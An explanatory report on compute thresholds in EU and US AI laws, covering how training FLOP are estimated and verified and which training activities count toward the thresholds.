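# Compute thresholds in AI regulation: how they are measured, how chip supply moves them, and what happens when they are changed

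## Compute thresholds and the laws that use them

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of operations on specialised chips, and since 2023 several governments have used that number to decide which models to monitor. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 operations. California, New York, Illinois and a bill now before the US Congress use a threshold ten times higher, 10^26.

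The legislators who set compute thresholds mostly have no control over the supply of chips. Chip companies make the chips, cloud companies rent them out, and the US government decides which of the best ones foreign buyers may have. Can a fixed threshold work consistently while others determine how many chips exist, what they cost and who gets them? Does it help when lawmakers change the threshold or replace compute with another measure?

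### Amounts and speeds

Compute thresholds apply to the amount of calculation a task takes, although "compute" can also mean hardware, as when a company complains that it is short of compute. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on a number with a fractional part. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares an amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In this comparison, FLOP/s is the car's speed. A slow cluster of chips can reach 10^25 FLOP if it runs for long enough, just as a slow car can cover as much ground as a fast one if it drives for longer.

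*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip. Its peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, one A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A thousand A100s would need about a year, and ten thousand would reach 10^26 in the same time. Real training runs take longer because their chips don't run at peak speed throughout.

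In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a very large and varied body of data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on smaller sets of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and training pushes it towards answers that score well. Once the model is deployed, every reply to a user takes a small amount of further compute, called inference compute. For a popular model, the replies can use far more compute in total than training did, but none of these thresholds count it. The American laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training.

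### From a number to a duty

A developer estimates how many operations a model's training will take and compares the total with the threshold in the law. If the total is higher, legal duties apply without an official first having to decide that the model is dangerous. The threshold's legal effect differs between the European and American statutes.

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties on model makers for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable general models, whose misuse or failure could do harm on a large scale. The legal test for this category is capability, and under Article 51(2) a model is presumed to meet it if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that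 its model, exceptionally, carries no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also add a model below the threshold to the category on its own initiative. Providers can later ask for a reassessment, which they file through the Commission's online system, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The California Department of Technology must review this definition every year. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the law however capable it is, and a developer can't get a model above the threshold exempted by arguing that it is harmless. A company that has only begun a training run is already a "frontier developer" if it intends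 to use that much computing power. New York and Illinois define their frontier models in the same way.

The difference matters once the threshold no longer fits the models it was meant to cover. Under the European presumption, the Commission can correct a wrong initial classification one model at a time. Under an American definition, the error remains until someone with the authority to amend the text does so. Anything that changes what 10^26 operations amount to, such as a glut of cheap chips, therefore directly changes who has the duties.

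The American states also filter developers by revenue. California reserves its heavier duties for "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up below that revenue that trained a model past 10^26 operations would have to publish some information about it, but not a full safety framework.

### The lines as they stand in December 2026

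President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, introduced the first compute threshold to take effect. It was set at 10^26 operations, a figure that later statutes also use. Companies developing a model above that threshold had to tell the federal government about their current and planned training, their protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Anyone with a computing cluster whose theoretical peak exceeded 10^20 operations per second also had to report it. A cluster running constantly at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

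President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025. By then California's legislature had passed a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, but the governor had vetoed it. The state's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, then amended it to more closely match California's law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the final version has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's, with some stricter terms. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each.

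Illinois is the latest state to join. Governor Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. On 30 November, Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed it as taking effect on 1 January, but only part of it starts then. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to file a disclosure with the state and the protections for whistleblowers begin in 2027, and the safety frameworks and outside audits in 2028. Lawyers disagree about when incident reports begin. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028, but the engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, doesn't delay them, so 2027 is more likely.

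| Law or bill | Status | Number | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission can fine since 2 August 2026 | 10^23 FLOP, if the model can generate text, speech, images or video (non-binding guideline) | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Same dates | 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
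| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 10^26 operations (definition) | Transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million of revenue: also a published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | 10^26 operations (definition) | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also a published framework, an ownership filing and a share of the regulator's costs |
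| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | 10^26 operations (definition) | Much as in New York. Above $500 million: also a yearly outside audit |
| US FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), text of July 2026 | In committee; not law | 10^26 operations (definition) | Large developers: a published framework and a yearly audit. Very large ones: also assessment by a licensed outside body |

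The European dates have one exception. Providers that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Rules shared by California, New York and Illinois can affect AI models nationwide. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, and a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for the rest of the country. Bills with the same threshold have not always passed elsewhere. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill with the same 10^26 threshold and the same $500 million test cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

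The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would override much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees that day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) prints the threshold as "10✖26", which literally means 260 operations. This is plainly a typo for 10^26. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives 10^26 as the threshold in the sponsors' June discussion draft.

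The bill's heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. These tests should cover a company that has raised a lot of money from investors but sold little, which a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would miss.

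The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that reverses much of this by letting state laws stand where they protect the public more than the bill does. The full revised text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December on a combined package. By 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Trahan was considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the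 current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce the FRONTIER Act again.

### Why legislators chose compute

Heim and Koessler's central argument is that a filter applied before a model's public release must rest on something the developer knows early. A company can estimate the compute for a training run before the run begins and count the total before release. Most of the alternatives aren't available early enough. Tests of dangerous capabilities need a model to test, and the number of users is unknown until after release. An estimate of the risk itself would be the best measure in principle, but it is much harder to make.

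Outsiders can also check the figure, since a cloud provider that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. California's legislators evidently cared about the same properties. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

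Compute thresholds would be of little use if compute were unrelated to danger. The connection starts with scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's prediction error. Error falls quite smoothly as compute rises. Lower error tends to come with greater capability, and greater capability with more scope for harm, though each step is looser than the one before. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could have predicted that jump from the smooth fall in error.

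Heim and Koessler also use the link to answer a worry about evasion. A developer can always stay below a threshold by using less compute, but with the same design and training method, the resulting model will be weaker and so less worrying. This argument depends heavily on the training method staying the same, but methods improve, and each improvement lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler accept this and expect the link between a fixed threshold and a given level of risk to weaken gradually. Their case for leaving a threshold unchanged for any length of time depends on that forecast.

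They want compute used only as an initial filter, to show regulators where to look and require companies to examine what they have built. They do not think it should settle which safety measures a company must take, since it is "only a crude proxy" for capability and a cruder one for harm. The state laws more or less follow this approach. They use compute and revenue to determine which companies are covered, and each covered company must then publish a framework setting out the capability thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe.

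The remaining advantage they list is cost, which is also the one most exposed to changes in the chip market. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms, but only as long as they can't afford 10^26 operations. The National Law Review estimates that the Illinois thresholds cover a handful of companies today and may capture more as computing gets cheaper.

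## How training compute is counted

A developer has to calculate its training compute from other records, such as how many chips it used and for how long, because chips don't yet keep a total that a regulator could rely on. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) sets out two methods. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. The architecture method calculates compute from the model's design and the amount of training data. A provider may use either, or any other method that is accurate enough. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act according to them.

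### Chips, hours and utilisation

The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak which the run achieves on average. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If the cluster mixes several kinds of chip, H is a weighted average of their peak speeds.

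Three of these numbers are easy to find. The developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and the manufacturer's datasheet gives the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to determine. A chip reaches its peak speed only when all its arithmetic units are constantly in use. In real training they often aren't, because data takes time to arrive from memory or other chips, and some calculations can't start until others finish. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Epoch AI, a research institute with a large public database of AI models, assumes a narrower range of 30% to 50% for large training runs in its methods guide, *Estimation*.

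A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, about that of Nvidia's H100 on 16-bit numbers, performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second at 40% utilisation. A training run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore need 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 of these chips would take about 145 days to reach that threshold and about two weeks to reach the European threshold of 10^25.

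The 10^26 run would take 96 days at 60% utilisation and 289 days at 20%. Adding chips shortens it in proportion. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 100,000 H100s in one cluster by July 2024. A cluster of that size would need 29 days at 40% utilisation, two and a half times as long as at the chips' theoretical peak. The cost of the run is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price of a chip-hour at the time.

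### Where the factor of 6 comes from

The architecture method counts the operations in one full pass through the model and multiplies them by the number of passes made during training. For a large model built on the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, this comes to roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a word or part of a word.

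Most of a transformer's parameters are weights arranged in grids called matrices. When a token passes through a layer, the layer multiplies each weight by one incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so it performs about two million operations per token. The token's passage through all the layers, ending with the model's prediction of the next token, is called the forward pass.

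The backward pass then calculates how to adjust the weights to improve the prediction. It does two calculations, each taking about as many operations as the forward pass. It sends an error signal back from the last layer through the same weights, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. It also calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, by multiplying the weight's input by the error signal at its output and adding the product to a total for the current batch of examples. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per weight, and the whole cycle takes six.

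When fine-tuning a model, developers sometimes freeze some of its weights and train only the rest. The error signal still has to pass back through the frozen weights, but developers don't need to calculate how much each one contributed to the error. Erben and colleagues therefore count four operations for a frozen weight instead of six.

Many chips perform a multiplication and an addition together as a single instruction. Epoch AI counts that instruction as two operations because chip makers usually do so when they state peak speeds. A developer who counted it as one would report half as much compute for the same training run.

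D is the number of tokens that the model processes, including repeats. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters whose developer ran a dataset of 61 billion tokens through it 164 times. The Commission therefore sets D at about 10 trillion tokens, which gives a total of about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting the dataset only once would have given 1/164 of that total.

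The formula omits some smaller amounts of computation. The largest comes from attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with others in the same text, and it grows per token with the length of the text. This omission matters little for most training runs. Erben and colleagues applied the formula to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed count that included attention gave 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more. They recommend a more detailed formula if developers start to train mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

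The Commission's safeguard here is weak because it only requires that the model be dense (using all its parameters for every token) and have a parameter count well above one-twelfth of the number of input tokens. A model with a billion parameters passes the second test even with an input of a million tokens, so developers can't use that test to detect training texts that are too long for the formula.

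### The 30% margin

Neither method gives an exact answer, and the Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its method, its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. The Commission says it allows the 30% margin partly because a provider may have to estimate the total before training is complete.

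The 30% margin applies to the estimate and does not change the threshold. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and that figure is accurate to within 30%, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold of 10^25. A run reported at 1.4 × 10^25 could have used only 9.8 × 10^24. An estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 can therefore meet the Commission's standard without showing which side of the threshold the model is on.

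A provider in this range can't use the margin to excuse a final count above the threshold. If it estimated 9 × 10^24 before training and its final count came to 1.1 × 10^25, the presumption of systemic risk would apply and it would have to notify the Commission. Most developers can avoid the problem because they choose the size of a run in advance. A developer that plans for 7 × 10^24 stays below the threshold even if it has underestimated by the full 30%. The margin doesn't apply to the American laws, since the guidelines interpret only the AI Act.

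The free choice of method matters more for models in this range than for others. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The results typically differed by a factor of about 1.4, which is more than the Commission's margin allows for. Outsiders often have to guess some of the inputs, though, and a developer with its own logs should get more accurate results.

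They suggest that providers calculate both figures and take the harmonic mean, an average that is closer to the lower figure. For estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, while the ordinary average is exactly at the threshold. The Commission didn't adopt this suggestion and left the choice to providers.

### DeepSeek-V3, counted both ways

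Few companies publish enough about a large model for outsiders to try both methods. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese AI company, did so for DeepSeek-V3, a model that is now two years old. Its technical report gives 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training data and 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training. (A GPU is the type of chip used here.)

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The idle parameters perform no operations, so the architecture method should count only the active ones, which gives 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, moving the model from about a third of the European threshold to about six times the threshold. The Commission's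 formula uses the total number of parameters only because it is for dense models.

The hardware method still requires a figure for utilisation. DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. A later paper on the same system, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), reports two speeds achieved on 2,048 of these chips: 385 and 432 trillion operations per second per chip, or 38.9% and 43.7% of the 16-bit peak.

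The two answers differ because there are two ways to count the operations in attention. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so about half of the comparisons between tokens don't affect the result. Only one of the two methods counts that half. The Commission's guidelines don't specify which method is correct.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
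| Hardware, unused half of attention left out | 2.664 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 385 trillion FLOP/s | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Hardware, all of attention counted | 2.664 million GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × 432 trillion FLOP/s | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

The hardware results are 12% and 26% higher than the architecture result. All three cover only pre-training. DeepSeek reports a further 124,000 GPU-hours for later stages, which would add about 5%.

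This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods share most of their inputs. Engineers usually calculate utilisation instead of reading it off the chip. They count the operations the model's design requires per token, multiply by the number of tokens processed per second, and divide by the chip's peak speed. The hardware result therefore includes a more detailed architecture count. The measured speeds imply about 2.5 × 10^11 operations per token with the unused half of attention left out, compared with 2.2 × 10^11 from the simple formula, and that difference accounts for the whole 12% gap.

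The GPU-hours aren't independent either. DeepSeek states that a trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take exactly 2.664 million. The company seems to have multiplied its measured speed by its token count instead of adding up the hours on its cluster. The calculation shows that DeepSeek's published figures are consistent with each other, but confirming that they are true would take an outside record, such as a cloud provider's bill or an electricity meter reading.

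If DeepSeek reported its GPU-hours correctly, they set an upper limit on the training compute. If the chips had run at their full 16-bit peak for all 2.788 million GPU-hours of training, which no real run achieves, they would have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold.

### Precision and the choice of peak speed

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but take less work to multiply. Halving the bits, from 32 to 16 or from 16 to 8, lets the same chip do roughly twice as many operations per second. For this reason, most developers now train in 16-bit or lower precision, and DeepSeek did much of its training arithmetic in 8 bits.

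The Commission counts every floating-point operation as one, whatever its precision, as does Epoch AI in its database. The reasoning is that higher precision adds little to what a model can do. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

Under this rule, a developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can cross a threshold in about half the time on the same chips. Total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules, avoids this by multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers, so a chip does not score higher for running twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

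Precision also causes a common error in the hardware method. A chip has a different peak speed for each number format, and people sometimes multiply the peak for one format by the utilisation for another. The H800's 8-bit peak should be about twice its 16-bit peak, so the 385 trillion operations per second that DeepSeek achieved is 39% of the 16-bit peak but only about 19% of the 8-bit peak. Either peak gives the same total when multiplied by its own utilisation figure.

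Combining the peak for one number format with the utilisation for another gives the wrong total. An outsider who knew that DeepSeek trained in 8 bits might reasonably use the 8-bit peak with a standard utilisation of 50%. Over all 2.788 million GPU-hours, that gives 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about two and a half times the measured figure and within 1% of the European threshold.

Some clusters run several jobs at once in different formats, and the utilisation figure can't separate them. Erben and colleagues then recommend using the peak for the smallest format, and acknowledge that this may overstate the total.

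The AI Act counts only floating-point operations, while the American state laws also count integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers). The difference is small today because developers do nearly all their training in floating point. It could grow if they adopt designs such as BitNet, which replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on single-bit weights. If a developer carried out those operations on integers, they would count under the American state laws but not under the AI Act.

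Erben and colleagues estimate that for a large BitNet model the factor of 6 could fall to as little as 0.16. They divide 6 by the ratio of energy used, so the result reflects electricity savings rather than a reduction in operations. It doesn't fit well with the rule that every operation counts as one, however little energy it uses.

### Who can check the figure

Regulators start with the compute figure the developer reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of the technology for monitoring AI chips, found that the EU, the UK and the US under President Biden's order all lacked independent technical means of verifying such figures.

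The EU requires providers to document their training compute, training time and energy use, and the Commission can request the records. Its staff can compare the hardware and architecture results with each other and with any other evidence. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a provider hasn't complied. A provider could understate its compute several times over and still pass this test, so it would catch careless reporting more easily than fraud. It also can't detect a provider that has falsified all its inputs consistently, which is one reason Erben and colleagues discuss protecting employees who expose false figures.

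Energy use is a better check because the figures come from a meter, not from the spreadsheet behind the compute estimate. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other uses in the building. On those figures, the 20,000-chip cluster from the earlier example would draw about 28 megawatts, and the 145-day run would use about 95 gigawatt-hours. Electricity use a third as high would be hard to reconcile with a claim that all the chips ran the whole time. But a meter can show only roughly how many chips were running, not what they were calculating, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

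Cloud providers can report more about a customer's use because they already record the type and number of chips, the hours used, the network connections and the power drawn for billing. Ansari rates monitoring through these records as one of the few methods ready to use now. One proposal he describes would have a cloud provider add up a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold. For a 10^26 threshold and the chips in the example, a warning at the halfway point would come at about 35 million chip-hours.

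Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by the pattern of power and network use. In one set of tests it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to disguise a training run.

Cloud records are incomplete evidence of training compute. They give an upper limit on a customer's training compute, since some of the chip-hours may have been used for other work. A customer can split a run between several providers, and a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider for a regulator to ask. Even a separate provider may belong to the same corporate group as the developer. The Commission may also need help from other governments to get records from the roughly 75% of data centres that are outside Europe.

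Outside researchers rely on public information. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from a model's design when it can, because it usually has to guess the utilisation when it uses the hardware method. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators because they consider chip-hours less commercially sensitive than a model's design and dataset. The two recommendations are compatible because a regulator can demand the utilisation figure, which an outside researcher usually can't do.

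Epoch AI gives each estimate a confidence grade, with a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. The range extends a factor of three above and below a "confident" estimate, a factor of ten for a "likely" one, and a factor of about 31 for a "speculative" one. The "confident" grade applies when the developer has published the main inputs. OpenAI published very little about GPT-4, so the estimate for that model relies on second-hand reports and is graded "speculative".

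For many commercial models, outside estimates of training compute are too uncertain to show whether a threshold applies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based largely on comments from Anthropic suggesting that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The range runs from 1.1 × 10^25, just above the European threshold, to the American threshold of 10^26. For Claude Opus 4, also from 2025, Epoch AI's reasoning gives a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes the American threshold. Outside estimates work better for a model such as DeepSeek-V3, which is well below both thresholds and whose developer has published the inputs to the calculation.

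When it has even less information, Epoch AI infers a model's compute by comparing its scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute is known. This method is a poor basis for applying a compute threshold, which is meant to work before anyone has tested the model. It would also overstate the compute used by a developer with unusually efficient methods.

Some researchers want to measure training compute on the chips themselves. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the risk that a developer with its own data centre could claim to use 80% of its compute to answer users and 20% for training, when the whole site is working on one large training run. The power draw and the number of chips might look much the same in both cases. The paper proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to log the chip's operations and check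 the data that enters and leaves it.

Adding up the counts from thousands of chips is difficult because the chips constantly exchange results, so the same work can be counted twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends the new result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first chip would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each chip instead keeps a separate entry for every chip whose work has contributed to its data. It sends this list with its results, and the receiving chip adds any new entries and keeps the higher number for those it already has. A list covering a million sources would take only about 30 megabytes.

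A developer might also try to hide earlier training by importing its results into the cluster disguised as ordinary data. To prevent this, the system could require an auditor to vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or delay the data for months. With a cap of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by repeatedly restarting from its previous results.

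None of this is close to use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with such a processor built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, from when a manufacturer starts work on them. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development. Adapting the H100's existing performance counters, which track operations among other things, would be cheaper. But Nvidia designed them to find faults, and a determined developer could probably tamper with them through the chip's firmware, its built-in control software. In the near term, Ansari would use them only for domestic regulation, where cloud providers are willing to cooperate.

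## Which computation counts as training

A model's compute total depends on which operations a law counts. Every law with a compute threshold counts pre-training. But developers of modern models also generate artificial training text, run experiments that fail, have the model answer millions of practice questions and update it after release. The laws differ in how much of this other work they count, so the same model can be above 10^26 operations under one law and below it under another.

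### What the laws include

The EU has the broadest rule. Recital 111, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, covers work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model) and fine-tuning. The European Commission's guidelines generalize this into a rule that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

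That broad count applies when a provider checks its model against the 10^25 threshold. For general-purpose models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, so one model can have two official totals.

The American state laws have a shorter list. *California SB 53* (2025) includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same wording. The law firm Cooley notes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that post-training can therefore push a model over the threshold even if pre-training didn't. Neither law mentions synthetic data, but both use the words "shall include", so a court could decide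 that the list is incomplete.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did not specify which computation counted. According to Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, the order left the technical conditions to the Secretary of Commerce and, besides its main threshold, set a lower one of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The U.S. Department of Commerce's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, but applied the main threshold to a "training run". It was therefore unclear whether a developer had to add a pre-training run of 8 × 10^25 operations to a later reinforcement-learning stage of 3 × 10^25. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump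 revoked the order.

A hypothetical project shows how much the rules can differ.

| Activity | Compute | Counts under the EU guidelines? | Counts in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private training text | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Not mentioned |
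| Total | 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP | 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP | 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, without the unmentioned work |

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, which gives 7 × 10^25 operations. Including the compute used to generate text would raise the total from 8.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26, above California's threshold of 10^26, so the developer's duties there depend on whether that compute counts. The model exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 on any of these counts. For a project a tenth of the size, counting that compute would determine whether the model exceeded the European threshold instead.

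### Discarded work

The Commission counts some of the compute spent on discarded text, but not all of it. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training text and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. If it tries a new way of generating training text, finds that it doesn't work and throws the results away, it can leave that compute out, because nothing from the experiment went into the model, even though the researchers learned from it.

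Exploratory research is exempt for the same reason, even when it leads to a more efficient training method. A lab that spends heavily on experiments can therefore get a better model for the same official compute total. Evaluations and red-teaming are also exempt, so more thorough testing can't push a model over the threshold.

Chip records don't separate these kinds of computation. A cluster's chip-hours include failed experiments and safety tests along with the final training run. They also include the recalculation of intermediate results that a chip deleted to save memory, which the Commission likewise exempts. A developer using the hardware method therefore has to record what each job was for.

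### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, the parent. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article by the law firm Cravath, notes that this can produce powerful capabilities with a fraction of the usual compute. The Commission requires the developer to count the compute the parent used to write the training text, unless that text is public, but not the compute used to train the parent. The exemption is practical, since a developer may be unable to tell such text apart from other public data.

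Suppose the parent model has a trillion active parameters and its developer pre-trained it on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The parent then generates a trillion tokens of private training text. Generation needs only the forward pass, or two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 50-billion-parameter model on that text takes another 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

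The small model's total under the European rule is 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold and about 2% of the computation used to train its parent model. Nearly nine-tenths of that total comes from the parent generating synthetic training data. If the state laws exclude synthetic data, the total under them is 3 × 10^23 FLOP. New York's original law had a separate clause for distilled models, but the legislature removed it.

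The European rule is harder to follow when the parent model belongs to another company. A developer that pays for access to a commercial model usually doesn't know how many active parameters the model has, so it can't calculate how many operations were used to generate the text it bought.

The guidelines are less clear about a provider distilling its own model. The Commission treats anything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and it mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. On one reading, a provider would have the same duties for a small model distilled from a model with systemic risk as for the parent model. But the exemption for the parent model's compute would make little sense if the two were always the same model.

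### Families of models

Developers often release many versions from a single pre-training run. The guidelines treat these as one model and add up their compute. A provider has to estimate the total before pre-training starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring the total throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP that receives 3 × 10^23 FLOP of further training each month would cross the European threshold in the fourth month. Counting training after release goes further than the recital's phrase "prior to deployment" suggests.

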